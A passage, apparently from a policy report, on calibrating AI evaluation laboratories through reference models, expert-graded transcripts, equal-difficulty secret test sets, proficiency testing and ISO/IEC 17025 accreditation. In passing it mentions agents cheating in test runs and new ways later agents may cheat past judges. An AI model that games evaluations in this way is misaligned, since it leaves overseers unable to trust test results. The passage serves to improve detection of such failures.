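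An open model's weights make a more consistent reference than a water sample, which can deteriorate or vary from bottle to bottle. Every copy of the weights is identical, and a digital fingerprint can confirm it. Llama-3.1 405B would therefore have been a suitable reference for the pilot. The organiser would also have to freeze the software that runs the model, the numerical precision and the sandbox, as well as the scaffold and tools if the reference is an agent.

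Commercial models are less suitable as references because developers update and eventually withdraw them. A developer could promise to keep an old version available to testing laboratories for several years, but outsiders would have to trust that nothing behind the service had changed. An open reference also becomes less useful as tests get harder or easier. A model that scores 96 per cent on GSM8K can reveal a laboratory that marks correct answers as wrong, but not one that marks wrong answers as correct. A set of weak, middling and strong references would cover more of the scale. The organisers would have to replace them one at a time so that old and new references overlap.

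Laboratories shouldn't simply adjust other models' scores by the error they find on the reference model. If a tight token limit lowers the reference model's score by 6 points, it may lower a more long-winded model's score by 20 points and leave a terse model's unchanged. The laboratory has to fix whatever caused the error.

### Reference transcripts with agreed scores

A reference transcript is a record of a model's run that experts have already graded. The organiser sends the same collection of transcripts to every laboratory, which grades them with its usual program, judge or staff. Because the model's answers are fixed, any differences in the grades come from scoring alone. Transcripts also remain usable after a developer withdraws the model that produced them, and grading them costs far less than running an agent.

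A collection of 300 refund conversations might include 60 with an invented policy. If a laboratory's judge finds 54 of them, the judge's sensitivity is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Comparing judges more closely would require a collection with more violations than ordinary use produces, including rare ones. The collection should also include runs with cheating, time-outs and half-finished harmful actions, because laboratories often differ in how they treat these.

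Agreeing on the scores is the hardest part. In the joint exercises, annotators disagreed about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In the multilingual exercise, four South Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they looked again. Requiring a single answer in these cases would reward laboratories for guessing the panel's view. The organiser could instead publish the share of experts who chose each grade and measure sensitivity only on the clear cases.

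A fixed collection of runs can go out of date, because judges that handle familiar failures well may miss the new ways in which the next generation of agents cheats. The organiser would therefore need to add new runs regularly and keep some of them private to avoid contaminating future judge models.

### Secret sets of equal difficulty

Repeated comparisons need new items, because known items risk contamination and let laboratories tune their set-ups to them. But if the new items are harder, a laboratory's score will fall even if its work is no worse. The organiser therefore needs several secret sets of items of equal difficulty.

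Drawing items at random from one large pool isn't precise enough for close comparisons. With the variation between conversations assumed earlier for the refund agent (a variance of 0.06), two random sets of 500 could differ in difficulty by up to about 3 points by chance. The organiser can reduce this difference by running several systems on the whole pool and giving each set the same mix of easy and hard items. A few shared items, or item response theory, can help link the sets.

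Two test sets that are equally difficult for today's models may not be equally difficult for later ones. For example, they may match for models that fail mostly at arithmetic, but differ for a new model that never makes arithmetic mistakes but misreads tables. School examiners have a similar problem, but pupils change much more slowly than language models. The organiser would have to recheck the sets with each new generation of models, which risks exposing the items to developers.

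### Proficiency tests

A proficiency test evaluates the laboratory rather than the method. The ISO/IEC 17025 definition, quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Proficiency testing*, requires "pre-established criteria" and a comparison between laboratories. ISO/IEC 17043, described in ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2023), sets out what makes an organiser of such tests competent and impartial. The Network's exercises were interlaboratory comparisons but not proficiency tests, because nobody could pass or fail.

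Organisers often report a z-score, which VSL's *Why Proficiency Testing Is Essential in a Data-Driven World* describes as a way to tell normal variation from a systematic problem:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation allowed for the test

By convention, a z-score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and one beyond 3 calls for action. If an organiser had assigned Llama-3.1 405B a GSM8K score of 96 per cent and allowed a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Singapore's first result of 89.9 would have had a z-score of −4.1. The institute would then have known to check its software without seeing anyone else's code. iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* also covers qualitative observations, which would include verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe".

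Choosing the assigned value is harder in AI than in chemistry, because nobody can prepare a language model with a known hacking ability the way a chemist can prepare water with a known amount of lead. Organisers could use the participants' consensus, but if most of them use the same faulty harness, the consensus will be wrong and the one careful laboratory will fail. Scores also depend on elicitation. On SQuAD2.0, the American institute's score was the furthest above the average because it had put the most work into its prompt. A test that penalised high and low scores alike would discourage laboratories from finding out what a model can do.

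An organiser could get round this by testing laboratories on a system whose behaviour it controls. A programmer could write a simulated refund agent that invents a policy in exactly 8 per cent of conversations, or leaks a card number only when a customer asks in Portuguese. The organiser would then know the right answer. This would test whether laboratories can detect and count failures, but not whether they can draw out the full ability of an unfamiliar model. To test the latter, organisers could set a minimum score and let laboratories exceed it.

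### Accreditation

Accreditation combines these checks. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, an outside body examines a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment, records and impartiality, then accredits it for particular tests. For example, a laboratory might be accredited to measure refund errors by checking a payment database, but not to run hacking tests.

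According to Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024), the standard also requires laboratories to compare themselves with others through proficiency tests, other interlaboratory comparisons, or both, but gives no guidance on what those other comparisons might be. A joint exercise like the Network's might therefore count towards this requirement even without a pass mark. An accreditation body would still have to decide how far to trust an exercise in which one institute ran nearly all the tests.

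Accreditation is awkward when tools change quickly, for example when a supplier withdraws a judge model that a laboratory has validated. Accreditation bodies can grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within set limits. Sensible limits for AI tests would allow a new judge only after the laboratory has graded the reference transcripts with it, and a new version of the harness only after the laboratory has run it on the reference model.

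Accreditation shows only that a laboratory can carry out a test competently. The laboratory can still get a misleading result for reasons outside its control, for example if the developer gave it a different version of the model from the one customers use.
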